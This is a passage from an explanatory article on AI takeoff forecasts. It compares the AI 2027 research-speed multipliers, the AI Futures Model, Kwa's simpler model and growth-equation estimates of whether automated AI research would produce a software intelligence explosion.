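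The third method reuses the survey of five employees, who estimated how fast AI would progress if each person at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers for overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that software supplied half of progress, so they doubled this figure to get software progress alone, then multiplied by 2.5 for quality to reach 24. If software supplied three-quarters of progress, the same answers would give about 16.

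Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the second and third methods gave such similar results, and they settled on 25. But the two methods are not independent, because both include a factor of 2.5 for quality. That factor comes from a survey of eight of their friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The friends estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median person. Their median estimate was 6.25. A real company already has a mix of people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland counted half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.5. If the friends overrated their best colleagues, both methods give results that are too high.

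Greenblatt's formula gives a rough check. Thirty times as many workers at 30 times the speed is 900 times the labour, which would make software progress about 42 times as fast with research compute held fixed. A 25-fold speed-up is therefore not unreasonable for an AI that really meets the definition, but nobody has tested the formula on anywhere near so large an increase in labour.

### Beyond human ability

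The last two multipliers also depend on the eight friends' answers. For research taste alone, their median estimate of the gap between a company of the best researchers and a company of median researchers was a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 25 by 10 to get 250. The same reasoning would have given a further multiplier of about 18 for artificial superintelligence, but they used 8 because they expected diminishing returns.

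AI 2027 argues that research taste varies a great deal even among top researchers, with no sign of levelling off, so there is probably a lot of room for AI to improve on the best human. That seems plausible, but a survey about colleagues cannot show how much room there is. An AI with far better taste might get ten times as much from each experiment as they do, or only twice as much because the results of most experiments are hard for anyone to predict.

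### The Amdahl's law objection

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), by the blogger Steve Newman, is the best-known criticism of the multipliers. Newman argued that some parts of AI research, perhaps cleaning data or designing tests, would be harder to automate and would hold back the rest. Under Amdahl's law, research could go 2,000 times as fast only if no more than 0.05% of the original work remained at human speed.

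Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection and argued that AI can do more than speed up the existing steps. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to shorten it, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 2. But if AI chooses experiments that are each worth five times as much, progress can still go five times as fast. Newman found this answer insufficient, arguing that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill that AI is likely to acquire late, and that better choices cannot compensate for every other bottleneck.

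In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt pointed out that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant ability. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat people at whatever task would otherwise hold research back, so by definition no important step remains at human speed. This persuaded Newman to withdraw part of his argument in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once an AI reached a milestone.

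But a broader definition also makes the milestone harder to reach, and Newman said he might increase his estimates of how many years people would need without AI. In the formula, increasing those estimates has the same effect as lowering the multipliers. If people needed twelve years instead of four to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, the step would take 1.2 years with AI help instead of 0.4.

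Newman also still doubted that a company could achieve such large speed-ups with roughly fixed supplies of compute, human experts and real-world data. The limit on data seems especially important. Lifland said in the discussion that he would mostly treat data collection separately from the multiplier, although the forecast assumes that AI-generated data will ease any shortage. In small-scale tests by Patel and Han, better data improved efficiency more than better training recipes did. If that also holds at the frontier, and some of the data has to come from people, an important part of progress might speed up much less than the multipliers imply.

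Newman also objects that, whatever definitions are used, the forecast combines many guesses in sequence, and the authors could seldom check one against an independent estimate. Confidence in the final date should therefore be much lower than confidence in any single step. The authors did not dispute this, and later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

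### Errors in the timelines model

The scenario assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and a separate forecast supports this date. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two models, one of which extends the trend in METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. They gave a 40% to 45% probability that this length would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

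The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued in a long 2025 critique of this forecast that the forecasters had barely justified their choice of curve and had done little to test the model against past data. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the forecasters' median, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. Counting from March 2025, AI would be able to complete tasks of any length by the end of 2028 whether it started from tasks of one minute or one hour, so the choice of curve largely determines the result in these runs of the model.

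Lifland still defends this general kind of growth. He argues in AXRP that AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the measure has to become infinite at some point. This argument doesn't establish when that will happen, and he accepts that estimates of the timing will depend on intuition until forecasters agree on a trend to extrapolate. He changed the model in response to some of titotal's points but rejected the argument that this kind of forecasting has little value.

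Two errors in the timelines model concern the speed-up. The first was a bug in the code. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the gain from AI (the multiplier minus 1) to grow geometrically, but the code applied the growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway through the rise from 1.1 to 8.5, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months too early. The intended method would hardly change the takeoff forecast, because the multipliers there start at 5. The first step would take 0.41 years instead of 0.40.

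The second error was to ignore that research gets harder over time. The multiplier compares progress with what people alone would achieve at the same moment. The timelines model treated this as equivalent to a comparison with the pace of 2024, but researchers have found many of the easier improvements since then. The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake, at least in principle, because its human-only years are the time people would need from each milestone onwards.

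So titotal's critique mainly casts doubt on the scenario's dates, and less on its speed-up figures of 5 and 25. But it does show that a mistake about intermediate speed-ups can easily shift a forecast by most of a year.

### Slower estimates from FutureSearch

Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave estimates for AI 2027, and they predicted slower progress. Four of them estimated 0.55 years for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, compared with AI 2027's own estimate of 0.3. Three estimated one year for the next step, assuming that a superhuman researcher arrived in 2027, again compared with 0.3.

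The FutureSearch forecasters' answer for the second step implies a much lower multiplier. They thought people alone would need only 11.5 years for it, compared with 19 in the AI 2027 forecast, but they expected it to take more than three times as long as AI 2027 did once AI was helping. Dividing the human-only years by the time with AI help gives an average multiplier of about 12, compared with about 64 for AI 2027. Dividing one median by another is crude, and three forecasters are no better a sample than the eight friends, but the difference is large and suggests that people outside the team who looked closely at the question did not find the higher multipliers persuasive.

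The FutureSearch forecasters also expected the superhuman coder much later, with a median of 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic. *Comments on AI 2027* clarifies that they were not authors of the scenario. The scenario's authors all considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year for a superhuman coder, even when their medians were later.

### How the scenario compares with reality

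The scenario's predictions are specific enough for AI Futures Project, which wrote it, to grade them. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised this to roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. An automated coder is a somewhat lower bar than a superhuman coder, because it only has to replace a company's human coders and doesn't also have to be 30 times as fast and as numerous.

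The research speed-up is much further behind the scenario than the other measures are. In the scenario, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. The measure is so far behind partly because the authors have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story begins. When they published the scenario, METR had not yet released its first trial of software developers, which found that AI slowed them down. AI Futures Project still counts the lower estimate as a real lag behind the scenario, although it makes the pace harder to express as a percentage.

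The overall grade is therefore a poor guide to the takeoff figures. It averages measures such as company revenue and benchmark scores, which could keep pace with the scenario even if AI did little to speed up research. The research speed-up, the graded measure most closely related to the multipliers, is among those that have fallen short. Nobody can yet check the multiplier of 5 directly, because it applies to an AI that does not exist, and the multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 apply to AIs that would come later.

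Lifland now gives a median of about two years from an automated coder to superintelligence. In his AXRP interview, he thought there was probably a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years. He and his colleagues have replaced the fixed list of multipliers with a model that calculates the speed-up from coding ability, research taste and compute.

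## How do newer models project the speed-up?

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows a leading AI company year by year and recalculates at each step how much the company's AI speeds up its research. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a much smaller model based on the same ideas. In both models, AI does nearly all AI research by about the early 2030s, but they differ on whether software progress then accelerates sharply. In autumn 2026, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by more than either model had implied.

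### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The first stage ends with an automated coder. The model estimates when this will arrive from the growth of the company's chips and staff, the current level and trend of AI's coding ability, and the level that would count as an automated coder. As AI takes over more of the coding, research goes faster and the next improvement comes sooner. Slower growth in chips, investment or recruitment would slow research and delay the next improvement.

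The second stage begins with the automated coder and ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches the best human's, so the company no longer needs human researchers. How long the stage lasts depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when chips are scarce, how good AI's research taste is at the start, and how quickly it improves.

Taste has its own stage because faster coding soon stops helping much, whereas better taste gets more out of the same chips. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each estimate that the best researcher's taste is about four times as good as the median researcher's. An AI whose taste went from the median level to the best would let the company learn about four times as much from its experiments without more chips.

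In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves its own taste. Meanwhile, ideas get harder to find, and the result depends on which effect is stronger. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no more chips and no better coding. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's original settings, it happened in 38% of the simulated runs. Some runs went from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalled until the company had more chips.

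With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. He raised the second figure to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and AI's effects on the wider economy.

### Why the first version was slower than AI 2027

With typical settings, the forecasters' previous model projected full automation of coding in 2027 or 2028, while the new one projected it in 2032. AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new evidence. The older model overestimated how much AI would help in the years before coding is fully automated.

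That assumption matters because those years make up the whole first stage. Suppose an automated coder is six years away at the pace of progress without AI's help. The wait would be three years if AI doubled that pace on average, and five years if AI made it only 1.2 times as fast.

The forecasts have since moved most of the way back. These are their median dates for an automated coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

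| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | – | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | – | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an automated coder would need, from three years to one. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change alone moves the forecast arrival of an automated coder about six months earlier.

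The ranges around the August medians are wide. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland added time for mistakes he might not know about, because he was glad he had done so with the AI 2027 model. Halstead worried that AI's honesty and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill, and so become what holds AI back.

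### Three ways to date an automated coder

Until August, the model used time horizon alone to set how capable an automated coder must be. This is a weak basis because nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite length is enough. People also disagree about whether the doublings in time horizon will speed up. Kwa found that changing the one setting that controls this could move the automated coder's projected arrival from 2028 to 2049.

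Lifland and colleagues therefore added two more anchors. One is revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points that AI has gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extend that relationship and guess how much the leading company would be earning when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips the company sets aside for customers.

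The other anchor, and the one they trust most, is coding uplift. It has no agreed measurement, but it is much clearer what value would count as an automated coder. Their simple version has three inputs: today's uplift, the uplift of an automated coder, and how quickly the gain from AI doubles. The gain is uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If uplift is *u* today, the target is *U* and the gain doubles every *d* months, then

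months to an automated coder = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today and sets a target of 20. The gain, which is uplift minus 1, doubles every five months and has to grow from 1 to 19. On these estimates, uplift would be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty, and it would reach 20 a little over a month later. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

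| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift of an automated coder | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 20× | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2× | 5 months | 20× | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4× | 5 months | 20× | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2× | 3.5 months | 20× | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2× | 5 months | 32× | 25 | September 2028 |

The choice of target affects the forecast least. The full model gives 32 for a typical automated coder, and using that as the target adds less than four months to the forecast. This low sensitivity is the main advantage over using time horizon, where the target is the hardest thing to guess.

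The starting value matters more, and the evidence for it ranges from barely above 1 in METR's trial to 4 in the March survey of Anthropic staff. In autumn, staff reported 12. If that figure is taken literally as coding uplift, an automated coder would be about four months away. If staff overestimate by a factor of three, it would be about 13 months away, counting from October 2026.

The doubling time also comes from surveys. Staff estimates of the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 rose 12-fold, doubling about every two months. But the second survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Treating the same rise as if it had taken about a year corrects for this and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more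 slowly. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same proportion, the doubling time is still right, so it may be more reliable than the survey answers themselves.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave nearly the same date, and took this as some reason for more confidence. It is only a small reason, because he chose the inputs for all three himself. He did not calculate the results beforehand, but his sense of how fast AI is moving probably influenced every choice.

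### Improvements have to wait for training

The August version also simulates the company's training runs. When the company finds a better training method, it has to train a model with that method before the model can help with research. Earlier versions treated the method as if it made the company's AI more capable immediately.

The time it takes to train a new model hardly matters while progress is slow, but it matters a great deal in a takeoff. Suppose software efficiency doubles every month and a training run takes three months. By the time a model is ready, the company's newest methods are eight times as efficient as those used to train it, so the AI doing the research is always that far behind. The company could train smaller models more often, but they would be somewhat less capable.

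Adding this delay made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland and his colleagues had overlooked it, and Halstead suspects that the model lacks other similar delays. So in a quarter of his simulated runs, he requires at least six months between an automated coder and an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

### Kwa's simpler model

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa tries to find out how much of this detail is necessary. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He spent about 15 hours on it and chose assumptions that tend to slow projected progress.

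| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do | Eventually all coding, then all research | Approaches 100% of research but never reaches it |
| Can extra work on one task make up for too little on another? | Slightly | No |
| Research taste | A separate skill that can exceed the best human's | Not separate, and no gains from superhuman taste |
| Unlimited labour with fixed chips | Progress reaches a ceiling | No ceiling, but steeply diminishing gains |

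Only the difference in the last row favours faster progress in Kwa's model. He thinks it has little effect on the results, because the balance between labour and chips does not shift enough over the period for the ceiling to matter.

His central equation is

growth rate of software efficiency = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(−β).

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, *C* is compute, and *S* is the software efficiency reached so far. The last term makes each further improvement harder. The first term is Amdahl's law. All the researchers move to the tasks that AI cannot do, so those tasks get ten times as many people at 90% automation and a hundred times as many at 99%. In the model, AI does its own tasks so fast that they never cause delays.

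The share *f* follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa estimates that it was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. With values from the middle of his ranges, *f* reaches 99% after effective compute grows about two-million-fold. He assumes that software efficiency initially grows 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, *f* would reach 99% in late 2031, just under six years after the start. Kwa's simulations, in which AI speeds up research while the growth of compute and staff later slows, give a median of 2032. These two changes roughly cancel out, so his date depends much less on AI speeding up its own development than the AI Futures Project's dates do.

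The two models differ most sharply in the S-shaped curve. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so it crosses 100% at some finite level of ability. A curve of the same shape that levelled off at 100% would have reached only 95% at that level. People would still be doing a twentieth of the tasks, and work could go at most about 20 times as fast. Kwa considers the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary, but a curve that never reaches 100% is also a strong assumption, because it means people will always have to do some part of research.

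### How much faster is research at 99% automation?

Nearly complete automation produces a surprisingly small progress multiplier in Kwa's model, because experiments still need chips. The exponent α determines how much the extra labour speeds up progress. It is between about 0.1 and 0.35 under Kwa's ranges, and 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula.

| Share of research automated | Research labour | Progress multiplier, α = 0.1 | Progress multiplier, α = 0.35 | Progress multiplier, α = 0.55 |
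|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| 90% | 10× | 1.3× | 2.2× | 3.5× |
| 99% | 100× | 1.6× | 5× | 13× |
| 99.9% | 1,000× | 2× | 11× | 45× |

When AI research is 99% automated, software progress could be 1.6 times as fast as people could achieve alone, or 13 times as fast. Kwa found that the balance between labour and compute has a very large effect on this speed-up, but only a modest effect on when AI research reaches 99% automation, since labour and compute are both growing quickly.

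Kwa also projects that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher in 2035 than in 2026. This figure is much larger than any multiplier in the table because it includes the growth in chips and staff over those years. With values from the middle of his ranges, compute grows about a thousandfold, which alone raises research output more than a hundredfold. Growth in the human workforce multiplies output by a little under two, and automation multiplies it by another three or four. Most of the increase would therefore happen even if AI did no research, provided companies could still pay for the chips.

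In most of Kwa's simulations, software efficiency is between a thousand and ten million times higher by 2035. If it kept growing 5-fold a year, it would be about two million times higher. Software does not improve hundreds of times faster by then, because each improvement takes far more research, and there is no takeoff of the kind that AI 2027 describes. In many of the simulations, software progress is slower in 2035 than it is now, and automation only keeps it from slowing further.

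Kwa assumes that the cost of running an AI falls as quickly as the cost of training one, so after a millionfold efficiency gain, work that cost a million dollars in 2026 would cost one dollar. A company would also have about a thousand times as many chips to run it on. He therefore concludes that "medium" timelines, with no superhuman taste and no full automation, would still produce extremely powerful AI. He expects any reasonable model to project superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

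Kwa acknowledges that nobody can test his model against the past, because AI did too little research before 2025 to show up in the data. The first real test came in autumn 2026.

### The November revision

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The new figure puts the research speed-up five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, after it had lagged well behind.

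Kwa's model also fails to match METR's figures, which imply a progress multiplier of 1.9 to 2.3. For October 2026, the model gives about 1.2 with mid-range values, and only about 1.75 even if every value is at the end of its range most favourable to AI.

The AI Futures Model forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. The forecasters estimated the date in several ways.

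| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only simulated runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

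The first three methods assume that AI will not speed up progress any further, so their projections could easily be too slow. All five methods depend on data from Anthropic, and most depend on METR's assessment in particular, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. To get it, Lifland and his colleagues kept only the simulated runs that matched the observed speed-up. This is a sensible way to update a model that is basically right, but when at least 96% of the runs from the most aggressive version fall short of the observation, the model itself may be wrong, and the runs they kept would share its mistakes. In the typical run they kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training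 on its own. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because most of the runs they had kept were growing too fast. They looked for the reason the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

Some critics doubt the observation itself. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Improvement in Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was late in applying the same kind of training at large scale, and got the same one-time increase. That possibility weakens the argument that reasoning models came too early to explain METR's result. METR did see internal records that nostalgebraist could not, but its figure for AI's share of the acceleration is still a guess.

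Naam raises a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. This is a serious problem for the time-horizon anchor, but less of one for estimates of the research speed-up, since AI can save researchers a lot of time on short tasks.

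thezvi thinks the new forecasts go somewhat too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. That seems more reasonable than treating 2027 as the likely date, given how much depends on one partly redacted assessment of one company. But The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, so there is no obvious reason to expect the acceleration to stop.

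The same disagreement about causes affects how soon the progress multiplier might reach 5, which means an overall speed-up of 4 at a software share of three-quarters. The estimates here assume that AI's contribution to the pace of overall progress grows exponentially, as in the uplift rule. If the overall speed-up went from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the gain above 1 is doubling every 3.3 months, and the multiplier reaches 5 in about June 2027. If AI caused only half of Anthropic's acceleration, the November figure is 1.33, and the date moves to about January 2029. But a trend based on two points is unreliable. If the May figure was also too high and should have been 1.1, the January 2029 estimate changes to about October 2027.

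## Once AI does the research, does progress keep accelerating?

The dates for a multiplier of 5 assume that AI's contribution to research keeps growing exponentially. Much of that growth comes from AI taking over tasks from people, and eventually there will be none left to take over. After that, research can speed up only if the AI itself improves. Each software improvement gives the company more research labour from the same chips, but it also makes the next improvement harder to find. If the extra labour matters more, progress keeps accelerating, resulting in a software intelligence explosion. If the added difficulty matters more, progress jumps when AI takes over and then gradually slows.

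The evidence slightly favors acceleration, but it is weak. The acceleration could also be brief, with most of the speed-up coming from the initial jump.

### The growth equation

Most of this research starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. If *A* is the quality of AI software and *L* is the amount of research labour, then

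growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. It is usually below 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. As in Kwa's model, the exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. The constant *c* only sets the scale.

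With human researchers, progress slows down unless the company keeps hiring. Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows without hiring. If *A* measures how cheaply an AI of a given ability runs, then doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ − β).

As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio *r* = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

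The table shows what happens over ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, when λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (*r*) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | 87% | 115% |
| Time for ten doublings | 17 months | 5 years |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 4 times as fast | 4 times slower |

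In the accelerating case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 23 months. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Few if any researchers expect software to become infinitely good, so the equation must stop applying before then.

Here *r* always means λ/β. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) writes the equation for the amount *A* gains per year instead of its growth rate, and uses *r* for the exponent on *A*, 1 + λ − β. In the two cases above, Ord's *r* would be 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1.5 and 0.75. Both versions of *r* cross 1 at the same point, but their values are not otherwise interchangeable.

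### Estimating *r* from the past

AI has never done all the research at a company, so researchers estimate *r* from the period when people did it. If software improved at a steady rate in that period, research effort must have grown just fast enough to offset discoveries getting harder. In that case, *r* is the number of times software quality doubled for each doubling of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional test for an intelligence explosion.

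Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, applied the test to AI. They estimated that software improvements halve the compute needed for a language model of a given ability about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training a model and about four for running one. Estimates for other kinds of AI ranged from 16 months for image recognition to 25 days for the video game Dota. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, so *r* was probably above 1.

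That conclusion depends on the growth rates used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and software efficiency three- to tenfold. These would be the values of *r* if staff were the only research input.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | *r* if staff doubles each year | *r* if staff triples each year |
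|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 4-fold (Eth and Davidson) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

None of these values is below 1, but all are probably too high, because the companies were also buying many more chips for experiments. Some of the progress attributed to staff in the table came from those chips.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes values below 1.

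Chan and colleagues calculate what these estimates would mean if they still held after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

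However, the average λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. If researchers duplicated each other's work, progress would be less than twice as fast. The value of λ matters because *r* determines only whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. With the same *r* of about 1.4 but a λ of 0.6, progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast.

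These estimates call for caution for other reasons too. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published authors, which could bias *r* in either direction. If people in a neighbouring field also contributed, and their numbers grew faster than the number of authors counted, the true *r* would be lower. The estimates also cover years of rapid growth in compute, and some of the methods found then might have helped much less on a fixed set of chips. According to an automated summary of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, allowing for scarce compute for experiments would cut *r* to about a third and put it below 1.

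Other omissions would make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also treat a better AI as more copies of the old one, although an exceptional researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

The equation itself might also fail under these conditions. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have tested it mostly on fields that grew by a few percent a year. It also implies that unlimited labour would produce unlimited progress, but some problems have to be solved in order, so even a million AI researchers cannot begin the second step of a project until somebody has finished the first.

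Based on the historical data, a reasonable guess is that *r* is somewhat above 1 for research labour alone. The data don't establish that *r* would stay above 1 with a fixed supply of chips.

### How far the acceleration would go

Even if *r* starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because software can improve only so much. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate what happens after AI takes over all the research at a company whose compute stays constant. They assume 30 AI copies of each researcher, each working 30 times as fast, which gives the same 900-fold increase in research labour as in the AI 2027 forecast.

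This assumption about numbers is modest. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If an expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The range is 2 million to 200 million because the token estimates are uncertain.

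Three parameters largely determine the results of the simulation.

| Parameter | Range | Middle value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times the recent pace | 8 |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| How much software can still improve | A factor of 10^6 to 10^16 | About 10^10 |

The middle value of 8 is far below the 42-fold speed-up that Greenblatt's formula gives for the same increase in labour. Davidson and Houlden already adjusted their *r* for scarce compute and for AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

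They estimate a 60% probability that the explosion would compress at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and a 20% probability that it would compress at least ten. The probabilities of compressing the same amounts of progress into four months or less are 40% and 10%. They think progress 30 times as fast over a whole year would require a fundamentally new approach to AI, or vastly more room for software to improve than they expect.

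These results give a rough idea of how likely the larger speed-ups are. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. A year of software improving at 5 times the recent pace would equal two and a half years of overall progress, and the probability of that is somewhat above 60%. At 25 times the recent pace, it would equal twelve and a half years, and the probability is somewhat below 20%. These probabilities assume that AI can already do all the research and that the company never pauses to check its work.

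The simulation makes *r* fall by the same amount with each doubling, reaching zero when software can improve no further. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings, so the acceleration ends early. The rule in the simulation is that each doubling takes

2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before, where *p* measures how much extra labour helps when compute is fixed. A 900-fold increase in labour that makes progress 8 times as fast implies a *p* of about 0.3. With that value and the middle values in the table, software progress starts at 8 times the recent pace and peaks at only 9 times, when software has become about 50 times as good. By the time it is 250,000 times as good, the pace has fallen to about 4 times.

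So in a typical case, nearly all of the speed-up comes from the initial jump in labour, and the feedback loop mostly delays the slowdown. A long acceleration would need a higher starting *r*. If *r* started at 3, it would stay above 1 for two-thirds of the doublings.

Davidson and Houlden's largest remaining uncertainty is how far software can improve. They estimate that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, then add a partly guessed amount for improvement beyond that. Their range still seems too narrow, because even its lowest value allows a millionfold improvement, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite, doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so on that view the whole explosion would amount to about one year of ordinary progress.

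### Improvements come in rounds

The growth equation treats progress as continuous and leaves out the training delay that Lifland and his colleagues added to their model in August. Progress actually comes in rounds, in which one AI system helps build an improved one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It ranges from seconds for rewriting the software tools around a model to months for better pretraining and perhaps decades for a new way of making chips.

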